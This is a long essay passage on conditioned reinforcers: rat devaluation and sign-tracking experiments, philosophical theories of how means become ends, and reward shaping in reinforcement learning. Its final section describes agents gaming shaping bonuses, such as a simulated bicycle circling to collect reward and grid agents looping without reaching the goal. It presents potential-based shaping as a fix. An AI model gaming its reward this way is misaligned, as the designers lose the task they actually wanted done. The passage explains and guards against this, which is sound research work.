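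Signals further removed from the primary reward may keep their value after it is withdrawn. Rigoli describes experiments in which rats learned that one signal came before an electric shock, and then that a second signal came before the first. The experimenters presented the first signal without shock until the rats stopped reacting to it, but the second still frightened them. A temporal-difference learner would behave the same way, because it revises the value of a signal only when that signal occurs. By the same reasoning, a trainer who stops rewarding the last step of a sequence doesn't immediately lower the value of earlier cues.

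### Reacting to a signal for unwanted food

In 1975, Holland and Rescorla compared two ways of devaluing food after rats had learned about signals for it. In second-order experiments like theirs, a light comes before food, and a tone comes only before the light. Devaluing the food stops the animals reacting to the light but not to the tone.

A rat could have learned to react to the tone without connecting it with food. The light that followed the tone already excited the rat when the tone was new, so the rat could have come to associate the tone with that excitement. But its reaction to the light depended on expecting food that it still wanted.

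*Do rats learn conditional independence?* explains how Peter Holland later used this difference as a research tool. His rats received two signals in a row before food, so the first signal could make them expect food directly or could gain value from the second. He changed the training in ways meant to weaken the value gained from the second signal more than the direct expectation of food. When full, the rats responded less to the first signal than control rats did, but the result was largely reversed when the same rats were hungry. A signal can apparently produce both kinds of learning, and the animal's hunger affects which one the experimenter sees.

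Rigoli infers that the light was partly a means to food, while the tone had become an incentive fully independent of food. But the rats hadn't heard the tone since the food lost its value, so the tone's cached value could have been out of date. The usual measure, going to the food cup, may also exaggerate the difference between the signals. Rats go to the cup to get ready to eat, so a rat that finds the food disgusting has no reason to go there, but it might still work to turn on the light.

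### Working for a signal for disgusting food

Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) tested what happens when the primary reward is no longer wanted in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*. According to Rigoli's description, their rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, they gave the rats a lever that produced only the cue, and the rats pressed it repeatedly. Because the lever was new, the pressing could not have been an old habit.

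*Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (Burke, Franz and colleagues, 2007) describes a similar test with 11 rats. For two to three weeks, the rats received a 30-second light or sound paired with three flavoured sugar pellets. They were then split into two groups. One group ate the pellets and was immediately injected with lithium chloride. After two or three sessions, these rats refused the pellets. The other group got the same pellets and injections, but on different days, and kept eating them.

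For the test, Burke and colleagues removed the food cup and gave the rats two new actions to perform, pressing a lever and pulling a chain. One action turned on the food cue for one second, and the other turned on a control cue that had not become a signal for food. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats worked more for the food cue, and the devaluation did not significantly affect this difference.

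The experiment had so few rats in each group that it could easily have missed a moderate effect of devaluation, and even the overall preference for the food cue was only just significant (p = 0.043). But 12 other rats with undamaged brains gave the same result in a later experiment. Their preference for the food cue grew over the three days, although they got no food during the tests. They may still have been learning which action produced which cue. Each cue lasted only one second, compared with 30 in training, so the rats may also have learned little from the absence of food.

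The rats in the illness group had refused the pellets before the test, so they had already learned that the food was disgusting. But they had not yet experienced the cue followed by food they found disgusting, so a cached value for the cue would still be high.

### General value and the memory of a particular food

Burke and colleagues wanted to know why a rat will work for a cue that signals food. The cue might produce a general feeling that something good is coming, which would be the same for any food the rat liked equally. Or it might remind the rat of a particular food, such as a banana pellet.

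To separate these possibilities, the experimenters used a two-stage procedure called transreinforcer blocking, with two flavours of pellet that rats liked equally. In separate taste tests, rats that had eaten as much as they wanted of one flavour for 20 minutes then preferred the other, so they could tell the flavours apart. The experimenters varied the flavours between rats, so the ones given here are an example.

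| Stage | Signals | Food |
|---|---|---|
| First | Light A | Banana |
| First | Light B | Grape |
| Second | Light A with sound X | Banana |
| Second | Light B with sound Y | Banana |

The rats had nothing new to learn from sound X, because light A already predicted banana. With sound Y, light B had led them to expect grape, but they got banana. They liked the two equally, so the pellet was no better or worse than expected, and only its flavour was a surprise. They should therefore have learned to connect Y with banana without Y gaining any general value.

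The prediction-error calculation gives the same result. If either flavour is worth 1 and light B already has a value of 1, the error when banana arrives is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the cached value of Y should stay at zero and rats should not work for it.

The five rats trained this way worked for Y. They responded more for it than for X, and about as much as for light A, which should have had both general value and a link with banana. This is hard to explain with a single stored number, although the blocking may have been incomplete and Y may have gained a little general value.

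Burke and colleagues also summarise a related experiment, which they published in full in 2008. When the experimenters devalued the pellets, healthy rats stopped working for the cue whose only link was with a particular food. In the earlier experiments, an ordinary food cue had still reinforced behaviour after devaluation. Whether devaluation weakens a cue therefore seems to depend on what the animal was able to learn about it.

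Equal responding for A and Y also raises a problem for the earlier devaluation results. If a rat works as hard for a cue with one source of value as for a cue with two, the number of responses may be a poor measure of how much the rat values a cue. Devaluation could then remove much of a cue's value without reducing the number of responses. An experimenter might detect the loss by requiring more presses for each cue, or by letting the rat choose between a cue for the devalued food and a cue for food it still likes.

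### Two brain regions

In the 2008 experiment, Burke and colleagues also tested rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These rats worked normally for an ordinary food cue but not for the cue that only recalled a particular food. Single-cell recordings in *Orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to 'valueless' Pavlovian cues during unblocking* (McDannald, Esber and colleagues, 2014) support the idea that this region is involved in learning about more than a cue's general value.

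Rigoli concludes that the orbitofrontal cortex contributes when an animal treats a cue as a means to food, but not when it seeks the cue as an end. The experiment supports the first half. The second half depends on the assumption that working for a cue's general value is the same as wanting the cue for itself. But that general value could be only a stored estimate of how good the food used to be.

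Burke and colleagues also damaged the basolateral amygdala, a group of nerve cells deep in the brain, in 12 rats. Like healthy rats, these rats learned to expect food after the cue and came to refuse the devalued pellets. But they did not work more for the food cue than for the control cue, whether or not the experimenters had devalued the food. Knowing that a cue comes before food is therefore not enough to make an animal work for the cue.

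The amygdala may matter more for giving a cue its value than for using that value later. Burke and colleagues report that amygdala damage disrupts working for cues most when it occurs before learning, while damage to the orbitofrontal cortex or nucleus accumbens disrupts it even when the damage occurs after learning. They can't be sure which part of the amygdala was responsible for their own result, because in some rats the damage extended into the neighbouring central nucleus, which other experiments have linked with general value.

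Those experiments used a task called Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer, in which a food cue makes an animal work harder at an action it already knows. One form of this effect depends on the cue reminding the animal of a particular food, yet it persists after the experimenter devalues that food. Evidently, an animal's memory of which food a cue signals can affect its actions regardless of how much it now wants the food. So behaviour that survives devaluation may still depend on a memory of the food.

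### Whether devaluation affects sign-tracking

Sign-trackers approach and gnaw a lever that signals food when they could be waiting at the food tray, so they should be useful for testing whether a signal has become attractive in its own right. Morrison and colleagues trained 48 rats with a lever that came out for eight seconds before sugar water arrived. Then, away from the lever, they paired the sugar water with illness once for half the rats. In a test without sugar water, these rats touched the lever more than they had in training and tended to visit the tray less. Nearly all the change came from rats that had previously favoured the tray.

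This result fits the idea that the lever has a cached value, while the value of going to the tray is computed. The rats may have touched the lever more simply because they spent less time visiting the tray. The experiment is weaker evidence about committed sign-trackers, because all the rats visited the tray to some extent and few would have counted as sign-trackers by the standard that several other studies use. Morrison and colleagues instead split the rats at the midpoint of the group's own range.

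Later results are mixed. *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like* also found that devaluation made adult rats visit the food tray less but did not reduce their lever pressing. *Inactivation of the Basolateral Amygdala to Insular Cortex Pathway Makes Sign-Tracking Sensitive* describes a larger experiment in which rats filled up on the food to devalue it. Across all the rats, devaluation reduced both lever touching and tray visits. Sign-trackers became sensitive to devaluation when the experimenters switched off a connection between the amygdala and the insular cortex, a region involved in taste. These rats must have had some information about the food's current value, even if they didn't normally use it when approaching the lever.

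More training doesn't necessarily make a rat less sensitive to the value of food. *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* (Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues, 2020) compared the same rats after they had filled up on the training pellets and after they had filled up on ordinary chow. The rats were full in both conditions, but only eating the pellets made the pellets less attractive. Goal-trackers remained sensitive to the difference after extended training, when such rats usually start to pay more attention to the lever.

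The difference may also lie partly in the rats rather than the lever. In *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency*, rats learned to associate a light with food, and then the food with illness, before any lever training. Rats that later became sign-trackers kept going to the food cup when the light came on, even though they had learned to avoid the food just as well as the other rats. A rat that visits a food cup is therefore not always acting on the food's current value.

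### When disgusting salt becomes attractive

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, shows that attraction to a lever can also change at once. Robinson and Berridge squirted extremely salty water into rats' mouths each time a lever appeared, and the rats learned to stay away from the lever. They then used drugs to make the rats' bodies need salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before tasting the salt again.

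The rats must have combined some memory of the salt with their new need for it, because a cached value doesn't explain this change. The lever had only ever come before something unpleasant, so its cached value should have been negative. The need for salt couldn't have made the lever attractive by amplifying that value, since multiplying a negative number such as −3 by any positive number gives another negative number. Unlike Wolfe's thirsty chimpanzees, the rats had never experienced the need before, so they couldn't have learned a separate value for the lever in that state.

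This result is hard to reconcile with the finding that rats still approach a lever after the food it signals has made them ill. Perhaps bodily needs directly affect how attractive a signal is, while a learned disgust for food does not. That would explain why illness left lever touching intact in Morrison's experiment and why satiety reduced it across the amygdala experiment's rats as a whole. But it doesn't explain why the sign-trackers in that experiment became sensitive to satiety only when the experimenters switched off a brain connection. Salt may also be a special case, because animals develop a specific appetite for it when they run short.

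Whatever the explanation, the salt experiment is evidence against treating all sign-tracking as attraction to the lever for its own sake, because these rats wanted the lever only once they needed the salt it signalled.

### An outdated estimate or a new end

Rigoli treats the experiment by Parkinson and colleagues as proof that a cue can become valuable in itself, because its cached value has entered the rat's reward function. He rejects the objection that a reward function, by definition, can't contain cached values as too strict. He says that anyone who thinks a reward function can be learned must allow learned values into it.

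A definition shouldn't settle whether secondary rewards become valued for themselves. An estimate of future reward and a reward in itself may produce the same choice on the first day, but their effects differ over time. Suppose a rat can press a lever for a cue that no longer leads to anything. If the cue is a reward worth 4 in itself, the learned value of pressing will settle at 4. If the cue has only a cached value of 4, a stored estimate of the reward to come, that value will fall as the rat keeps seeing the cue with nothing after it, and the value of pressing will eventually fall to zero.

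The evidence from extinction better fits the idea that a cue's value depends at least partly on the food it signals. Cues that stop leading to food generally stop supporting behaviour. If a rat wanted the cue only for itself, the missing food would give it no reason to value the cue less. The decline isn't conclusive, because a rat could also grow bored with a cue it had once wanted for itself, but boredom should set in whether or not food still follows the cue.

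The devaluation results are consistent with this reading. In the experiments by Parkinson and Burke, the rats learned a new action to get the cue, which is good evidence that its value didn't depend entirely on how much they wanted the food at that moment. It is much weaker evidence that they valued the cue for itself, because a cached value that hadn't been corrected would have the same effect.

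A further stage of training would help to separate the two explanations. After making the food disgusting, the experimenter could present the cue before that food several times, and only then let the rats work for the cue. Other rats would see the cue just as often without any food. If the cue has an outdated cached value, the rats that get the disgusting food after it should lose interest faster than the others. If they still worked for the cue after many such pairings, that would be much better evidence that the cue had become a new end. If they stopped, the result would be harder to interpret, since a cue that keeps coming before disgusting food might become unpleasant in itself.

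Some simpler experiments also remain to be done. Rigoli noted in late 2025 that researchers had not yet established whether longer training makes a conditioned reinforcer more resistant to devaluation, as it does for many actions that earn food. They also hadn't tested whether animals will learn a new action to get a second-order cue, like Rescorla's tone, after the associated food has lost its value. He sees the same gap for safety signals. Animals prefer options that produce a signal that no shock is coming, but it isn't clear whether they would still want the signal if they no longer had any shock to fear.

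## Theories of how a means becomes an end

Even if a rat kept working for a cue that led to nothing else it wanted, researchers could still dispute whether the cue had become one of its ends. The answer depends on what it means to want something for its own sake. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several theories of this, most of them with people and money in mind.

### Mill on money and virtue

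In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill tried to prove that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. His evidence was that people desire nothing else as an end. By happiness he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, so he had to explain why some people seem to want money or virtue for its own sake.

Mill accepted that some people want money and virtue for their own sake. He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, and that people want it for what it buys. But they come to associate it with satisfying their other desires, and then they want to have it even if they don't spend it. Their desire for money can grow while the desires it once served are fading. Mill argued that money is then part of their happiness and no longer only a means to it. He thought people could come to love virtue in the same way.

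If a trainer's click worked the way Mill thought money does, the sound itself would come to please the dog after enough pairings with chicken. This is a stronger claim than calling the click a conditioned reinforcer. Mill also held that a person may keep doing something from habit after the desire for it has gone, and he denied that this makes the thing good in itself. A miser who saves only from habit is therefore not an example of a means becoming an end.

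Mill didn't prove that association creates new ends. A miser may hoard because he fears poverty, or because he likes to think about what he could buy, and in both cases he wants money for what it can do. To rule this out, Mill would have needed a miser who kept hoarding money he knew was worthless. He relied instead on what his readers had observed in themselves and other people.

The claim that money becomes part of happiness is also hard to understand. In "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore objected that Mill contradicted himself by saying both that people desire only pleasure and that they desire money for itself. Moore asked whether Mill meant that coins are part of a feeling of pleasure. A defender of Mill could reply that the part of happiness is the enjoyment of having coins, not the coins. But then the miser wants the enjoyment, and the coins are a means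 to it. On that view chicken is also only a means to pleasure, so the theory no longer explains how a click could differ from chicken. The remaining question is whether the dog would still enjoy the click if it no longer cared about chicken.

### Motives that outlive their origins

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) gave an account that doesn't rely on pleasure. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, as a tree no longer depends on the seed it came from, and he called this functional autonomy. He was arguing against psychologists who traced every adult interest to a few instincts or infant desires.

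Most of Allport's examples come from everyday life. A man goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. A good workman can't bring himself to do a careless job, even when his high standards cost him money. A student takes a course because it is compulsory and stays absorbed in the subject for life. A woman who didn't want her son looks after him at first because she fears the law and her neighbours' criticism. She comes to love him, and stands by him even when he becomes a criminal and uses up her savings.

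In each case, a new reward may have replaced the original one. The sailor may have come to enjoy the company on board, and the child may have been affectionate. If so, the motive still depends on a reward, though no longer on the original one. Similarly, pigeons that had eaten enough still worked for generalized tokens because they could also exchange them for water.

Allport also described experiments with animals. In one, Olson put collodion, a liquid that dries into a film, on rats' ears, which made the rats try to clean it off. He applied it again four days later. A month after the experiment began, he found no irritation under a microscope, but the rats still made many cleaning movements. Allport acknowledged that these results don't show whether the habit was permanent. In another experiment, rats continued for a time to take a long, difficult path to a goal after they had learned a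 short, easy one.

David McClelland argued in *Functional Autonomy of Motives as an Extinction Phenomenon* (1942) that motives like these may be slow to extinguish. The sailor's case fits this explanation well, because as a banker ashore he never makes the unrewarded voyages that would lower the sea's learned value. His longing could therefore last for decades and still depend on the rewards that first produced it.

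The workman is a better test because he practises his trade every day. Suppose he finishes 200 jobs a year and gets nothing extra for careful work, and that careful work loses 0.1 per cent of its learned value with each job. About 82 per cent of the value would remain after one year, but only 14 per cent after ten. Even slow extinction should therefore become noticeable over a career, unless occasional praise from a customer restores some of the value.

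An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying how often animals go unrewarded within the same period. Suppose rats have learned to work for a light that came before food. For several months, one group sees the light without food ten times a day and another sees it 100 times. If the light's learned value is fading, the second group should lose interest sooner, and both groups should eventually work no harder for it than for an equally familiar light that never came before food. If the motive has become autonomous, their effort should level off above that point and stay there. The experimenter would also have to ensure the light brought no other reward.

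William McDougall raised a different objection, asking why people don't walk or dress for the sake of it if practised actions turn into motives. Allport replied that only unfinished tasks and imperfect skills become motives. A learner is eager to drive, but an experienced driver just uses the car to get somewhere. Art and science can hold a person's interest for life because nobody finishes them. This reply makes the theory harder to apply to conditioned reinforcers. A click gives a dog nothing to finish or master, and a raccoon soon learns to drop a coin into a box, so neither the click nor the coin-dropping should become an autonomous motive.

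### Money as a tool and as a drug

*Money as tool, money as drug* (Lea and Webley, 2006) compared two explanations of why people want money. According to tool theory, people want money only to the extent that they can exchange it for other things. According to drug theory, money also acts on motives that evolved for other purposes, much as saccharin satisfies a taste for sugar without providing the energy. Lea and Webley suggested that money gives people the illusion of satisfying instincts to trade and to play with objects. They concluded that both theories are needed.

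In "Money as Tool, Money as Drug" (2006), Lea and Webley counted Skinner's and Allport's accounts as drug theories, because in neither does the desire for money depend on understanding what it can buy. But a desire can be drug-like in this sense even if the person doesn't want money as a final end. For example, an outdated cached value could make someone want money out of proportion to its use.

Much of Lea and Webley's evidence doesn't separate these possibilities. In one experiment they describe, patients hung from a bar for about 45 seconds when asked to hold on as long as they could, and about 75 seconds when strongly urged or hypnotised. When the experimenter offered them five dollars to beat their records, they held on for 110 seconds on average. This shows how strongly people want money, but not whether they want it for itself.

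Lea and Webley also cite money illusion, the tendency to judge an amount of money by its face value instead of by what it will buy. An employee who gets a 2 per cent pay rise when prices have risen by 4 per cent may be pleased, even though the new salary buys about 1.9 per cent less than the old one did. This could be a simple mistake about what the salary will buy, which even someone who wants money only as a tool could make.

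Lea and Webley make a similar argument from brain imaging. In an experiment by McClure and colleagues, people could win tokens for an online bookshop. Tokens available immediately activated brain areas associated with immediate reward, although the goods would take days to arrive. Lea and Webley consider this the opposite of what tool theory predicts. But prediction-error theories also predict an immediate response, because an unexpected token raises the amount of reward a person can expect.

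The collapse of a currency is a more useful test, because the money can no longer buy anything. Lea and Webley report that people then rapidly lose interest in it, as tool theory predicts. In countries with high inflation, people lose interest in the local currency but still want dollars, which remain useful. There are many anecdotes about people who keep obsolete money, but they usually keep a small amount, perhaps as a souvenir, so these anecdotes are weak evidence that people in general want money for itself.

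Misers may be different, but fear could explain their hoarding too. In a commentary on Lea and Webley, Simon Kemp and Randolph Grace point to dogs that learned to jump over a hurdle to avoid an electric shock and kept jumping long after the experimenters had switched the shocks off. A dog that always jumps in time never finds out that it no longer needs to. Kemp and Grace suggest that some people similarly overwork because they fear a poverty they never experience. A miser who never spends his savings would also never learn that he could safely do so.

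Other commentators questioned whether the theories differ enough to be useful. In *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), Ross and Spurrett argued that the distinction between tools and drugs is too loose to reveal much about money, since it is just as unclear how the distinction applies to sex, food and drugs themselves. George Ainslie accepted that money has an emotional value beyond what it buys, but didn't think a special instinct was needed to explain it. In his view, people get excited about things that are hard to get, and money makes a good prize because so many people compete for it as a tool. The excitement therefore still depends on money's usefulness, which would explain why a currency loses its excitement some time after it loses its use.

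### Wanting something as a reward

A theory of conditioned reinforcers has to distinguish wanting something for its own sake from having an outdated estimate of what it leads to. Timothy Schroeder proposes a way to do this in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and he and Nomy Arpaly develop it in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). According to their reward theory, a creature wants something for its own sake if it represents that thing as a reward, so that perceiving or thinking of it tends to contribute to the signal that drives reward learning. Desires usually lead to action and pleasure, but on this theory neither is what makes something a desire.

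In temporal-difference learning, the learning signal is the prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). A click could contribute to this error through r, as a reward in its own right, or through V, as a sign of reward to come. If either contribution meant that the dog wanted the click for itself, the same would be true of a click that merely predicts chicken, and of the sound of the fridge opening. That would leave almost no difference between means and ends, so the theory is more plausible if only a contribution through r counts.

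Suppose a dog presses a lever for the first time, hears a click and gets no food. The press has no learned value yet, the click has a learned value of 0.8, and γ is 1. If the click isn't a reward in itself, the error is +0.8 when the dog hears it and −0.8 when no food comes. The two errors add up to zero. If the click is also worth 0.2 in itself, the errors are +1.0 and −0.8, which add up to 0.2. In general,

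sum of the two errors = r(click) + r(food) − V(press)

V(click) cancels out of the sum because the learner adds it when the click sounds and subtracts it afterwards. A click that works only through V therefore makes the learning signal arrive earlier without changing the total, while a click that is itself a reward adds to it.

Under this reading of the reward theory, the dog does not want the ordinary click for itself, however hard it works to get one. Standard temporal-difference learning changes the learned value V but not the reward r, so practice alone would never turn the click into an end. The brain would need another process, such as the one Rigoli proposes, in which learned values become part of the reward function.

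A burst of dopamine after a click wouldn't show that the click had gained reward value of its own, because both r and V can increase the prediction error. A more informative test would be to let the dog hear thousands of clicks without food, until any learned expectation of food had faded. If an unexpected click still produced a larger learning signal than an equally familiar sound, the click would probably be rewarding in itself.

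The line between r and V may be less clear in animals than in the equation. Rats that become ill after eating a pellet learn to find it disgusting, so experience can apparently change how rewarding a food is. But the taste of food may be partly a prediction of how the food will affect the body. If so, even part of chicken's reward value would belong in V, and it would be harder to treat chicken as purely an end and the click as purely a means.

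### Dispositions and histories

Dispositional theories define desire by what a creature tends to do, without reference to the learning signal. Robert Stalnaker, in *Inquiry* (1984), describes wanting something as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this approach, a dog wants a click for itself if it is disposed to work for the click whether or not the click leads to food.

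The dispositional theory makes it easier for a click to count as an end. Rats in the devaluation experiments learned a new action to produce a cue for food that now disgusted them. A dispositional theorist could say that the rats wanted the cue for itself, at least for a while. According to the reward theory, they may only have had an outdated estimate of what the cue would bring. The dispositional theorist could avoid this disagreement by counting the cue as an end only if the rats keep working for it after long experience of what follows it, but that would exclude real ends that fade.

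Other philosophers, including David Papineau, explain the purpose of a desire by its history. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but animals have hearts because pumping blood helped their ancestors to survive. Similarly, the purpose of a desire is the past result that explains why the creature has it. Natural selection can provide this explanation, and so can training, which preserves some behaviours and eliminates others.

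It isn't obvious how this approach applies to a dog that got both a click and chicken every time it lay on a mat. Both results came before the dog lay down again, so either could be what the behaviour is for. The chicken is the better candidate, because clicks would have stopped working if the trainer had never given any food. Evolution is another reason to choose the chicken, since the ability to learn from signals presumably spread because it helped animals get things like food. The click would then be a means even if the dog worked for it all its life. The answer could change if a breeder kept only the dogs most eager for clicks, generation after generation. Their descendants would be eager for clicks because their ancestors' response to clicks, not food, had determined which dogs bred.

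### A raccoon that goes without food

Suppose a hungry raccoon has learned to get food by dropping a coin into a box. Like the Brelands' raccoon, it rubs its coins instead, but it never lets go of them, so it gets no food. The theories differ on whether it wants the coins for themselves.

| Theory | Does the raccoon want the coins for themselves? |
|---|---|
| Mill's association | Yes, if having coins has become pleasant and the raccoon isn't just acting from habit |
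| Allport's functional autonomy | Yes, if its interest in coins no longer depends on their link with food |
| McClelland's slow extinction | No, if its interest is still fading |
| Tool theory | No, and the theory doesn't explain why it gives up food |
| Drug theory | Not settled, though the coins may be triggering its feeding behaviour without feeding it |
| Reward theory | Only if coins contribute to learning as rewards and not just as predictors of food |
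| Dispositional theory | Yes, if it would seek coins whether or not they led to food |
| Selection and training history | Probably not, because its interest in coins exists because they led to food |

If the raccoon stopped rubbing the coins when it was full, this wouldn't prove that it had wanted them only as a means. A full raccoon also stops wanting food, which a hungry animal clearly wants for itself. The raccoon could likewise want the coins for themselves, but only when it is hungry.

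A better test would be to keep the raccoon hungry, feed it at times unrelated to the coins, and let it handle thousands of coins that never lead to food. If it gradually lost interest in them, that would fit both McClelland's explanation and the idea that the coins had kept a learned value that was out of date. A dispositional theorist could still say that the raccoon had wanted the coins for themselves at first, but the reward theory gives no reason to think so.

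The experimenter should also check whether the raccoon will work to get a coin. It may be unable to resist rubbing a coin in its paws but make no effort to get another. The coin may then only be triggering an innate feeding response, and the dispositional theory would give little reason to think the raccoon wants coins. If the raccoon learns to press a lever that produces only coins, and keeps pressing after its expectation of food has had time to fade, both the dispositional theory and the reward theory would support the idea that coins have become an end.

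Under a theory based on history, this raccoon's behaviour could still count as misdirected feeding, since its interest in coins came from their connection with food. That may be the best explanation of how the interest began, but it is a poor way to predict what the raccoon will do next, because an animal that keeps working for coins after they stop bringing food will probably choose them again.

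## Learned values and added bonuses in reinforcement learning

An experimenter can't directly observe whether a coin has become a reward in itself for a raccoon or only predicts food. In an artificial reinforcement learner, a programmer can print both the reward r, which comes from a rule the designer wrote or chose, and the learned value V, which changes with experience.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for putting a cup on a table and nothing for anything else. After many deliveries, the state of holding the cup has a high learned value, V, because a reward usually follows. This state is the counterpart of the click in animal training. If deliveries stop bringing a reward, the value of holding the cup falls as the robot keeps picking up cups.

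To speed up learning, the designer might add a shaping bonus of 0.1 whenever the robot picks up the cup. The bonus enters the calculation through r, which makes it the counterpart of food, although the designer may regard it as only a sign of progress, as some trainers regard a click. Picking up cups will keep some learned value for as long as the designer gives the bonus, even if no cup ever reaches the table again. In this respect engineers borrowed the word "shaping" accurately, since a puppy that touches the trainer's palm also gets real food.

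### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) gives an early and much-cited example, in which a program had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for riding towards the goal, but in their first experiments they did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Part of each circle took the bicycle closer to the goal and earned a reward, and the rest brought no penalty. Randløv and Alstrøm acknowledge that their reward function had rewarded this behaviour, in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

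A smaller example shows when circling pays. A learner starts at A and can reach a goal in five steps, through B, C, D and E. The goal pays 1 and ends the task. Entering B from A pays a bonus of 0.1, and the learner can step back from B to A for nothing. The discount γ is 0.95, so a reward counts for 5 per cent less with each step of delay. Going straight to the goal earns

0.1 + γ⁴ ≈ 0.91

Stepping back and forth between A and B forever earns 0.1 on every second step:

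0.1 + 0.1γ² + 0.1γ⁴ + … = 0.1 / (1 − γ²) ≈ 1.03

The learner therefore does best by never reaching the goal. More experience won't correct this, because the prediction error is zero once the learner's values settle at about 1.03 for A and 0.97 for B.

Without the bonus, a learner that regularly reaches the goal learns a value of γ³, or about 0.86, for B. This is far more than 0.1, but the learner can't collect it by going back and forth. Each step back to A, which is worth 0.81, produces a prediction error of about −0.08.

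In this example, circling beats the direct route only if the bonus is larger than γ²(1 − γ²), or about 0.088. A learner that gives more weight to future rewards is more likely to prefer circling. With γ at 0.99, circling earns about 5.03, compared with 1.06 for the direct route. With γ at 0.9 and the same bonus, the direct route is better, earning 0.76 compared with 0.53 for circling.

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) deliberately used a bonus like the one for the bicycle. Their agents had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through the one gap in a wall or a line of lava. The bonus rewarded every move that reduced the agent's straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. The agents did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs, and after training they looped in almost every episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that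 an agent could earn about 2.0 by going back and forth between two squares, but at most 1, before the bonus, by reaching the goal.

Designers sometimes address this problem by adjusting the sizes of the rewards. *CycleRL* (2026), which trains an agent to control a bicycle, rewards the agent for every moment the bicycle stays up, but gives more weight to following the required speed and direction so that the agent doesn't settle for standing still. This is like keeping the bonus for entering B below 0.088. The adjustment works only if the designer has anticipated the unwanted behaviour.

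### A bonus that the learner pays back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem whatever its size. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which usually reflects how close the state is to the goal. When the learner moves from s to s′, it gets the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the reward does not change the best policy (a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state). Suppose the potentials are 0 at A, 0.2 at B, 0.4 at C, 0.6 at D, 0.8 at E and 0 at the goal. The last column of the table shows each reward discounted back to the start.

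| Step | Bonus | Task reward | Worth at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.19 | 0 | 0.190 |
| B to C | 0.18 | 0 | 0.171 |
| C to D | 0.17 | 0 | 0.153 |
| D to E | 0.16 | 0 | 0.137 |
| E to the goal | −0.80 | 1 | 0.163 |
| B back to A, as the second step | −0.20 | 0 | −0.190 |

Entering B now gives a bonus of 0.19, almost twice the earlier one. Stepping back brings a penalty of 0.2 one step later, which is worth 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 at the start, so the total reward for the loop is exactly zero. The total for the direct route is about 0.81, as it would be without any bonus, but the learner gets some of the reward at every step.

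The payments cancel because the learner receives each state's potential on arrival and gives it back on departure. Over a path of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the last state has a potential of zero, the bonuses along every path from the same start add up to −Φ(first state), so they can't make one path better than another. The learned value of a click cancelled out in the same way when the dog pressed a lever and got no food.

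The result requires the bonus to use the learner's discount and the potential to depend only on the state. In a task that ends, every final state should have a potential of zero. If the designer left out the deduction of 0.8 on reaching the goal, the direct route would earn an extra 0.65. That would be harmless here, but in a task with several possible endings it could make a worse ending earn more reward than a better one. In a task that never ends, the potentials must stay within fixed limits so that discounting shrinks the last term to zero. Klassen adds that without discounting, every policy must eventually end the task.

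Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added bonus is safe in every task. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task. A plain bonus of 0.05 for entering B, for instance, would leave the direct route best. A designer can stop a learner from collecting a bonus repeatedly by giving it only once per milestone. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which route is best, for example by making a detour worthwhile.

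A potential can include milestones too. Klassen describes a task in which the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. The potential rose each time the agent collected the next flag. If the whole trip takes about 40 steps, the formula gives a potential of −36 at the start and adds 8 for each flag. The agent can't collect the same flag twice, because the state records which flags it already has.

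### A click charged in advance

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a designer can get the same effect by raising the learner's starting estimates instead of adding a bonus. He compared two learners that keep an estimate, Q, of the value of each action in each state. One gets the bonus F. The other gets only the task reward, but its estimates for each state start higher by that state's potential. If both have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts.

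Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and both learners step from A to B for the first time. The learner with the bonus starts with all its estimates at zero. It receives a bonus of 0.19, so its estimate for the step rises to 0.095. The other learner receives nothing, but its estimates at B start at 0.2. Its prediction error is therefore 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, and its estimate for the step also rises to 0.095.

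Their estimates at B still differ by 0.2, but the difference is the same for every action there, so a learner that chooses by comparing actions behaves the same way with either method. Wiewiora's result covers the most common rules for choosing, including always taking the action with the highest estimate, or usually taking it but occasionally trying another at random.

A bonus of this form is therefore an exception to the comparison with food. It is added to the reward, r, but has the same effect as a learned value that existed before training began. A trainer does something similar by charging a clicker (pairing it with food) before shaping starts.

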